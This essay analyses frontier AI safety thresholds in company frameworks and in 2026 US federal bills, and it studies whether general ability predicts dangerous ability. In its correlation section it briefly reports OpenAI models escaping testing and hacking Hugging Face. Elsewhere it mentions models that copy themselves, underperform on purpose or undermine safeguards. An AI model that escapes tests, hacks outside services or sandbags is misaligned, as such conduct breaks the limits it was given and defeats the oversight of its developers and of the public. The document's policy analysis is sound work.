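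OpenAI's framework has cyber levels, and one of them, Critical, took effect in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports on tests of Astra, a model still in preparation. After a few days of evaluations and some expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability and told the public the next day. At that level, the framework requires safeguards while a model is still under development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Outsiders knew from the published framework roughly what "Critical" meant and that it required action, but they could not have known from the 2025 text what the action would be.

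Google similarly withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public on 30 September and gave access only to a restricted group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program and assessments of the model against Google DeepMind's thresholds.

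Two months later Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The Responsible Scaling Policy allows the company to pause in situations that its commitments don't cover. Readers of the policy could therefore have known that a pause was possible, but not what would trigger or end one.

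### Anthropic reaches its AI-research threshold

The argument over Anthropic's AI-research threshold in 2026 was much longer, and part of it was public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. The company was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 was due to causes other than AI, but thought its models had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast.

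METR then reviewed the analysis with access to a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated that the private report's figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

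Evidence like this is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Benchmark results also show faster progress only after the company has done the research that caused it. Anthropic's policy addresses this delay by letting the company act on a doubling it expects, as well as one it has observed.

Anthropic used that option on 10 November. In a filing with the US securities regulator, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published a safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the report concerns a single model.

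Anthropic deserves credit for reaching a conclusion against its own commercial interest before the evidence was complete. But Zinner found no separate announcement, and the filing did not identify the future models or say how large the expected acceleration was. Outsiders have also had trouble checking the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason to keep research methods secret, and for an AI-research threshold it may even be a safety reason, but the public must rely on METR's summary.

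The policy calls for several measures at this threshold. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour. In November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, so it isn't clear how much changed immediately.

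### What thresholds do well

This approach is attractive because it matches safeguards to the danger. Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to address risks in proportion to their severity. Using security levels from the research organisation RAND, it recommends a moderate level for cyber ability, because defenders can use automation too and society can adapt if someone steals the model. It recommends a much higher level for a model that could automate AI research, because a thief could use it to build even more powerful models. A single test of general ability would give no reason to treat the two cases differently.

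A company can also adjust its thresholds faster than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic revised its policy in February, April (twice), May and July 2026, and one revision redefined its threshold for novel weapons to fit the threat better. Companies can use a threshold to set goals for their own staff well before a model reaches it.

Thresholds that start as one company's experiment can spread. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that if good safety practices help Anthropic attract researchers, customers and favourable press, other companies will copy them, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an obvious interest in this account, but it has some support. A dozen companies adopted similar policies, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for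 the EU AI Act.

### Vague levels and missing dangers

A company has a lot of discretion when its threshold depends on words like "significantly", "sufficient" or "severe". Two honest experts could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model provides "sufficient uplift". The Future of Life Institute complained that the thresholds were mostly qualitative, and that complaint still applies to the 2026 versions. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis, and Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its AI-research threshold required more subjective judgements than it would like.

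The developers reply that precise tests go out of date. Anthropic gave up its prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. These are fair reasons to leave the tests out of the policy, but they don't explain why the capability level has to be vague. Anthropic's definition of a novel weapon shows that a company can specify the attacker, budget, comparison and scale of harm without committing to a particular test, though someone still has to find a test that can measure whether a model has reached that level.

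A list of thresholds also leaves out some dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only threats that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is either instantaneous or irreversible. A model that slowly distorted public debate over several years might fail the last test, even if the total harm were enormous. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now handles it through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind kept an exploratory threshold for manipulation, and the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess manipulation, so the frameworks disagree about whether this danger is severe enough to include.

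OpenAI is also studying a second list of research areas, including models that copy themselves, underperform on purpose or undermine safeguards, where it is still working out what the threat is and how to test for it. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertain dangers, but a model could become dangerous in one of these areas before OpenAI has any threshold for it. Defenders of the EU's general test worry about the same gap in laws that rely on lists.

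### Companies that judge themselves

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is good enough. Both have a strong interest in the company's success. The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name the people or committees that decide. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls that section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

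Anthropic has added more checks than the other two. At least 200 employees must see each unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve any outside reviewers and can also request a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The METR assessment suggests that outside review can work, because METR published a disagreement with its host.

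Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic itself has placed above the AI-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. So the company's own judgement largely determines when a review is required. Reviewers can criticise a decision to release a model, but they can't block it.

### Revisions that loosen commitments

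A voluntary policy is only as firm as the company's willingness to leave it alone. Anthropic's first version promised a pause in development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Later versions changed it in several ways:

- In October 2024 Anthropic turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves into a mere prompt for more testing. It also doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six.
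- In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard.
- In February 2026 it replaced the promise to keep its own models' absolute risk acceptable with a set of company plans and a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry. It doesn't promise to follow the recommendations by itself.

The last change matters most because it removed the unconditional duty that had given the thresholds their force. For example, the recommendation on novel weapons is that a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers will not become much more dangerous. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models. It may well exceed that plan, but it no longer has to delay a model until it can make the argument.

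Anthropic has given reasons for the changes. The old three-month interval led its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly, and in 2024 it disclosed that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. It also concluded that self-copying at the level it had first chosen did not warrant ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and it did introduce regular Risk Reports and public safety goals. Some of the other developers' revisions were clearly stricter, such as Google DeepMind's lower "tracked" levels.

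A company should be able to change its policy when it learns something new, but outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat when the same company writes the rule, benefits from relaxing it and approves the change. Anthropic publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a list of differences, so outsiders can at least examine the changes. California's law makes some commitments harder to ignore, but Anthropic handles the legal definitions in a separate compliance document, so the framework that the state can enforce may differ from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

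### When a competitor is less careful

All three companies let their rivals' behaviour affect their own safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) highlighted a clause that would apply if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections. Google DeepMind may treat weaker safeguards on a competitor's equally capable model as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. It can also accept security below its own recommended level if it matches what others use for similar models.

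These clauses are based on marginal risk, which also explains California's exclusion for public information. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a filter on a second model won't stop a determined attacker. The second company would pay for a safeguard that annoys legitimate researchers and brings the public little benefit.

If three companies all reason this way, the first drops its filter, the second decides its own is now pointless, and the third has even more reason to follow. Each decision adds little risk by itself, but an attacker can now choose from three unprotected models, and the first company can no longer undo the damage by restoring its filter. A clause meant for cases where one developer is careless can therefore help lead all three to remove their filters.

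OpenAI has tried to limit this effect by committing to confirm first that the risks have changed, announce any adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are useful, particularly the public announcement, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. The company must also admit when the absolute risk is high.

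Anthropic's policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors, but these add obligations rather than relax them. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a model above the AI-research threshold, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong safety argument. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant rivals have such models under control, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, again with delays if needed. Neither commitment covers a careless rival that is close behind, which is the situation people worry about most and the one in which Anthropic has kept the most freedom.

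Anthropic's defence is that a pause by one careful developer might make matters worse, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and influence the rest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in such a case, and its decision in November to hold back new models makes that somewhat more credible. The argument depends on how much influence a leading company has and how much its own progress pushes the others to hurry. Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field.

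In its policy, Anthropic says it thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers, decided which of them had to make a safety case and judged whether the case was good enough. In November Amodei called for federal legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the speed of AI development.

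## Federal bills that would set hazard levels or block models

Congress has not passed a law of the kind Amodei called for, but several bills from 2026 would let the federal government block a dangerous model. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. The bills are still useful as designs because their drafters had to decide how much danger is too much and who can stop a model that reaches that point. State laws leave these decisions to companies or leave them out.

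According to Hashim and colleagues, three proposals from members of Congress (the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts) would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft.

| Proposal | Coverage trigger | Duty trigger | Intervention trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
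| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 operations in training | The developer's revenue and AI spending | Commerce finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier models | The model's level on a government hazard scale | Commerce finds the model unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Planned release of a covered model | Lack of approval |
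| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | For urgent reports, an evaluator's finding of an imminent listed risk | A court finds such a risk |

Other proposals would also let officials stop a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies.

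### FRONTIER: coverage by compute, duties by size

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their longer June draft, the Great American AI Act, which was meant to "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office. Much of the wording therefore comes from California's SB 53.

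The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (It prints the figure as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations if anyone took it literally.) Developers of these models fall into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

- A *frontier developer* has trained such a model or begun to. It must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
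- A *large* frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it did.
- For a *very large* one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. It must hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*, which reports at least every six months on whether the framework is good enough.

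The review of very large developers goes further than Illinois's audit, which covers only compliance. If a company sets its biological threshold so high that no model will ever cross it, a verifier can call the framework inadequate. The spending test brings the bill closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, but a company has to meet the revenue test too. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue would still have only the basic duties.

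### A different definition of catastrophic risk

The July text keeps California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The June draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison from the Future of Privacy Forum.

California's law refers to "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. FRONTIER refers to assistance "that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. That addition would cover many of the human-directed cyberattacks that California's law misses. If a gang used a model to write a tool for breaking into power companies, the tool could count as a cyber weapon even if a person controlled every step of the attack. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so it is less clear whether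 a list of flaws in one company's software would count.

The change from expertise to availability is harder to judge. The new wording could cover a simple, unpublished trick that no expert would find impressive, but it could also exclude a lot. If one company releases a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen, the same coaching from a second company's model is arguably "publicly available", so the second company could argue that its model adds no catastrophic risk. A separate exclusion for public information avoids this problem by counting only sources "other than a foundation model", but the drafters did not repeat those words in the weapons clause.

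The bill is stricter about incidents than California's law. Theft of a model's parameters counts as an incident even if nobody gets hurt, and so does "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The visa applications from Anthropic's test model probably would not have qualified as an incident in California, but they might have under this bill if the model was above the compute threshold.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

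Verifiers would judge very large developers by whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

A model might have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that would kill 500,000 people, an expected loss of 500 lives a year. If the model also sped up medical research enough to save 2,000 lives a year, its benefits would outweigh that risk. The developer would pass even if a cheap filter could halve the danger, because the standard requires only that benefits exceed risks. The chance of an attack could rise to 1 in 250 before expected deaths equaled lives saved.

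The standard requires someone to consider what society would lose without the model, which a pure hazard threshold leaves out. But it lets a more useful model be more dangerous, and it weighs benefits against risks even when the people who benefit are not the people at risk. The estimates would also be very rough, because nobody can distinguish a 1-in-1,000 chance of an unprecedented attack from a 1-in-250 chance with much confidence.

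The bill penalises very large developers for things like denying the verifier access, failing to respond to a report or misrepresenting the facts, but it doesn't fine a developer for failing the standard. The verifier can recommend corrections, and if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Supporters consider this flexibility an advantage. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, argues that fixed rules won't work for a technology that is hard to measure, and that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" will. The bill partly supports this, since a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out not to meet the standard. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and developers choose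 and presumably pay them, so the risk of losing a licence has to be the main thing that keeps them strict.

In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups ask for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards set by the government (ARI, 2026). FRONTIER leaves the content of those standards mostly to developers and verifiers. The regulator would write minimum requirements for frameworks, but the text does not direct it to define how much help with a weapon is too much.

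### Thresholds that can only rise

The regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, must review the coverage thresholds at least every two years. It is supposed to set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of more efficient algorithms, but it can only increase them.

Raising the compute threshold makes sense if 10^26 operations becomes routine for harmless models, but more efficient training would call for lowering it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take about 2.2 × 10^25 in two years. It would be just as dangerous but well below the threshold, and the regulator would need Congress to bring it back under the rules. Some leading models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so this problem could arise on the day the bill took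 effect.

### Emergency orders

The strongest power in the July text is in section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order can be narrow, such as a ban on one feature or one group of users.

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which rests on a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary can skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones can bring ten years in prison.

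Orders also apply by default to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A developer could not avoid an order by distilling the blocked model into a smaller one, even though the bill would not normally cover the smaller model without an order.

The Secretary may be able to act on an "imminent" risk long before anyone plans an attack. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm. A model that could foreseeably help someone make a weapon next year arguably presents that risk now. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, but no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional.

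Section 8 would also be the only way for the executive branch to stop a model on these grounds. In June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter. If section 8 had been in force and the department had acted because of an imminent catastrophic risk, Anthropic could have asked a court to declare the letter unenforceable. The department might still have avoided section 8 by giving a different reason.

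### What the revised version changed

The June draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. The preemption in the July text covered fewer subjects but had no end date. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk.

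People disagreed about what "new" meant. FAI, a policy group that supported the bill, described it as overriding new state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, counted the existing California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace. The difference matters for a company like Larkfield, which counts as large under California's law because its parent has $2 billion in revenue. Under FRONTIER, the group would also need to have spent $1 billion on AI in three years. If the group had spent less and the bill displaced California's law, Larkfield would no longer need a framework.

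Trahan's later version does not preempt stronger state laws, which removes this problem and Bullock's main objection. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill still relies on independent verifiers and has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised bill, although Trahan has said the two are still talking.

### SAFE AI: a common scale of hazards

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Maloy is a Republican, and the Act is the only one of the three current congressional proposals with formal support from both parties.

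Under the draft, the government rather than developers would set common hazard levels for three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would trigger specific required safeguards, so a developer's obligations would grow as its model became more dangerous.

The scale draws on two older systems. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by whether an accident could cause harm beyond the site, across the site or only close to the accident. Biological laboratories use four biosafety levels, from ordinary benches for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill to sealed facilities for deadly agents that may have no treatment. In both systems, the estimated hazard determines the precautions.

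The nuclear system also classifies a facility by the harm an accident could do, without counting its safety equipment. If the AI scale worked the same way, a chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent would stay at its level even after the developer trained it to refuse. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model followed the same principle. Under such a scale, a developer would need safeguards to keep its model but could not use them to justify a lower level.

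Under California's law, Larkfield chose when a model needed the virology filter. A hazard level set by the government would apply equally to Larkfield and its competitors, so none could gain an advantage by choosing a higher one. It would also address ARI's complaint that companies write their own rules.

A common scale requires officials to decide when two different dangers are equally serious. They might have to put a model that helps a graduate culture a virus at the same level as one that can break into a hospital network unaided, or explain why not. Nuclear regulators can start from the amount of radioactive material in a building, and biologists can start from the diseases a microbe has caused. Officials who classify an AI model have to infer its hazard from tests, and nobody has seen most of the harms in question.

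Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would rely more on government staff than the others would. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

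CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Like Anthropic's AI-research threshold, this power addresses the pace of progress as well as what a particular model can do.

The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, so the government's first hazard levels could be out of date when they took effect unless officials kept revising them. CAISI's funding was about $15 million a year when Trahan's office published its FAQ in June, and the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million. Without an increase on that scale, the agency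 probably could not keep qualified evaluators inside several of the world's richest companies.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

### MONITOR: approval before release

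Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the evaluations, as under FRONTIER. Schiff had argued for something similar in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

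FRONTIER would allow a model to go on sale unless the Secretary finds a reason to stop it, whereas a licensing system keeps it off the market until someone finds it safe enough. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a company that tests too little doesn't get a licence.

It also makes the coverage trigger much more important. If a harmless model falls under FRONTIER by mistake, its developer has to file some reports. Under MONITOR, the same mistake would delay a product, perhaps for months if there were too few evaluators.

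Schiff's news release, as carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". "Advanced" and "dangerous" suggest different tests for which models need approval. If only dangerous models needed it, the law would be circular, as with any hazard-based coverage trigger, because the application is meant to establish whether a model is dangerous. A licensing law therefore works better with a general coverage trigger and named hazards as the criteria for approval.

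Requiring approval before release would not by itself protect people from a model that its developer uses only internally, so it would leave out much of the danger from automated AI research and from theft of a model's parameters before launch. FRONTIER's emergency orders and SAFE AI's tests both apply to internal use.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would examine companies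 periodically and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

The numbers are close to FRONTIER's, but the procedure is very different. Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted by Hashim, objects that the judge would not have to consider the harm from *not* blocking the model.

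Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had been promoting since June. Its experience with the export-control letter that month provides a better argument than its spokesperson gave, because a public list of dangers, a stated level of harm and an independent judge would all make that kind of intervention harder. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, doubts that a regulated company should write its own test but still thinks a test that courts can enforce is far more useful than voluntary principles.

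Critics replied that the draft would protect Anthropic more than the public. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. The draft would override state frontier laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, though he credits its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

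Much of the disagreement is over whether a model stays available while the government and the company argue. FRONTIER lets the Secretary stop the model before holding a hearing, while Anthropic's draft keeps it available until a judge is persuaded. A company wrongly stopped under FRONTIER could lose up to 45 days of business before a final order that it can challenge in court. But if the government is right, Anthropic's procedure gives attackers extra days with the model, long enough for copies of an open-weight model to spread beyond anyone's control. A short provisional stop followed quickly by a judge's review would address most of Anthropic's concern at a lower risk to the public, but neither text provides for one.

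Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

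## Whether general ability and compute predict dangerous ability

If dangerous ability rises closely with general ability, the EU's general parity test and a hazard-specific trigger will cover nearly the same models, and lawmakers might as well use whichever is cheaper to run. If models can be strong in one kind of ability and weak in the other, the general test will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones.

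### A strong link among the models of 2024

The best-known measurement comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. The paper gave 26 chat models a general ability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, using principal component analysis, the method that Hobbhahn and colleagues later proposed for the EU. It then compared these scores with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless, but they test knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm.

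The comparison uses Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Ren and colleagues report negative figures because they count dangerous knowledge as a lack of safety. With the signs reversed, the results are:

| WMDP subject | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
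| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These correlations are high. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing. Training compute, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the models, predicted dangerous ability about as well as general ability did.

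So in 2024, a regulator who knew only a model's general score could have made a good guess at how well it would answer questions about dangerous subjects. This supports the premise of Recital 111. But WMDP tests knowledge, and a model can answer many virology questions correctly without being much use to someone in a laboratory.

### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves out

Suppose the true correlation between general and dangerous ability is 0.9, a little higher than Ren and colleagues found. General ability would then explain 81% of the variance in dangerous ability, because the share explained is the square of the correlation (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). The remaining 19% would be variation in dangerous ability among models with the same general score.

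That matters a lot near a cut-off. Suppose 100 models have scores on both measures that follow a bell curve. One rule covers the 16 models with the highest general ability, and another covers the 16 with the highest dangerous ability. At a correlation of 0.9, both rules would cover about 12 of the same models, so the general-ability rule would miss about four of the 16 most dangerous models and cover about four others instead. A model exactly on the cut-off for general ability would have about a 41% chance of being above the cut-off for dangerous ability.

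The real disagreement is probably larger, because the 2024 sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the best open-weight models of the time, and it is easy to predict that the smallest will know less about viruses. A regulator has to distinguish between models near the frontier, which are much more alike, and a narrower range of ability lowers the correlation. If the correlation is 0.9 across all models and the scatter is the same everywhere, it falls to about 0.72 among models with half the spread in general ability and about 0.57 among those with a third. At 0.57, general ability explains about a third of the variance in dangerous ability.

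Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a check with a much larger sample. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the single score explained 81% of the variation on average, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. For those with more than 25, it explained 71%. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, since the benchmarks being predicted also went into the score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do, and call their choice a simplification.

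### Knowledge, practical skill and willingness

Later studies have tried to separate the factors that make a model dangerous. One obstacle is that a model may know an answer but refuse to give it. For multiple-choice questions, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to A, B, C and D as the first token of its answer and counting the most likely letter as its choice. A model trained to refuse still gets credit for what it knows, much as Biden's definition applied regardless of technical safeguards.

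*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tests more than knowledge. It had 32 models generate protein sequences and estimated how often the results would be functionally dangerous. This rate correlated at 0.82 with how often a model produced a valid sequence and at −0.05 with how often it refused. The first correlation is probably due in part to overlap between the two measures, because an invalid sequence is unlikely to do anything. Still, the best predictor here was skill at one biological task. For one class of toxins, the two highest danger rates came from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, neither of which was its developer's most capable model. A test limited to the best overall models could have missed both.

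Although the overall correlation with refusals was near zero, the models that refused more than 90% of requests all had low danger rates, of 1.1% or less. Among the other 27 models, those that refused more often were somewhat more dangerous, with a correlation of 0.47. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* attributes this to skill, since the models that refused part of the time were also better at biology.

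*FUSE* (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and found that models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted misuse. Some of that resistance came from the service around the model, which silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests before any answer appeared. A company could quickly remove such a filter without changing the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) likewise suggests that hazardous knowledge and the tendency to refuse may be independent, and found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores.

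General ability is also a very poor predictor of whether a model will choose to do something dangerous. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, so general ability explained about 1% of the variance. This matters most for loss of control, where the danger comes partly from the model's own behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state's law did not apply to the incident. A regulator could have inferred from a high benchmark score that OpenAI's models were able to do this, but not that they would.

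Defenders of the EU test can accept all of this, because the assessments that follow classification can cover refusals and tendencies. Models whose *abilities* don't fit the general pattern are harder cases for them.

### Small models trained on biology

A model trained on DNA or protein sequences can be good at biology and have almost no general ability. By the usual rule of thumb, training a hypothetical model with 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion letters of DNA would take 6 × 3 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 3.6 × 10^22 operations. This is less than a two-hundredth of the EU's threshold, and below even the special threshold of 10^23 that Biden's order set for biological models. The model would also score zero on the benchmarks Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, because it couldn't read the questions.

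Ren and colleagues' 2024 correlations come from a sample of language models, so they can't show whether Newsom's warning about small, specialised models is right. Adding specialised biological models would weaken the correlations, but nobody can say by how much without a test that works on both kinds of model.

The danger of such models also depends on whether the user knows what to ask for and how to turn a sequence into a working organism or toxin. A general chatbot might help with that. The risk may therefore come from the combination of the two, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue about a company with one skilled model and another knowledgeable one. A rule that covers only the chatbot would leave out the other model.

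### Cyber skill and specialisation in code

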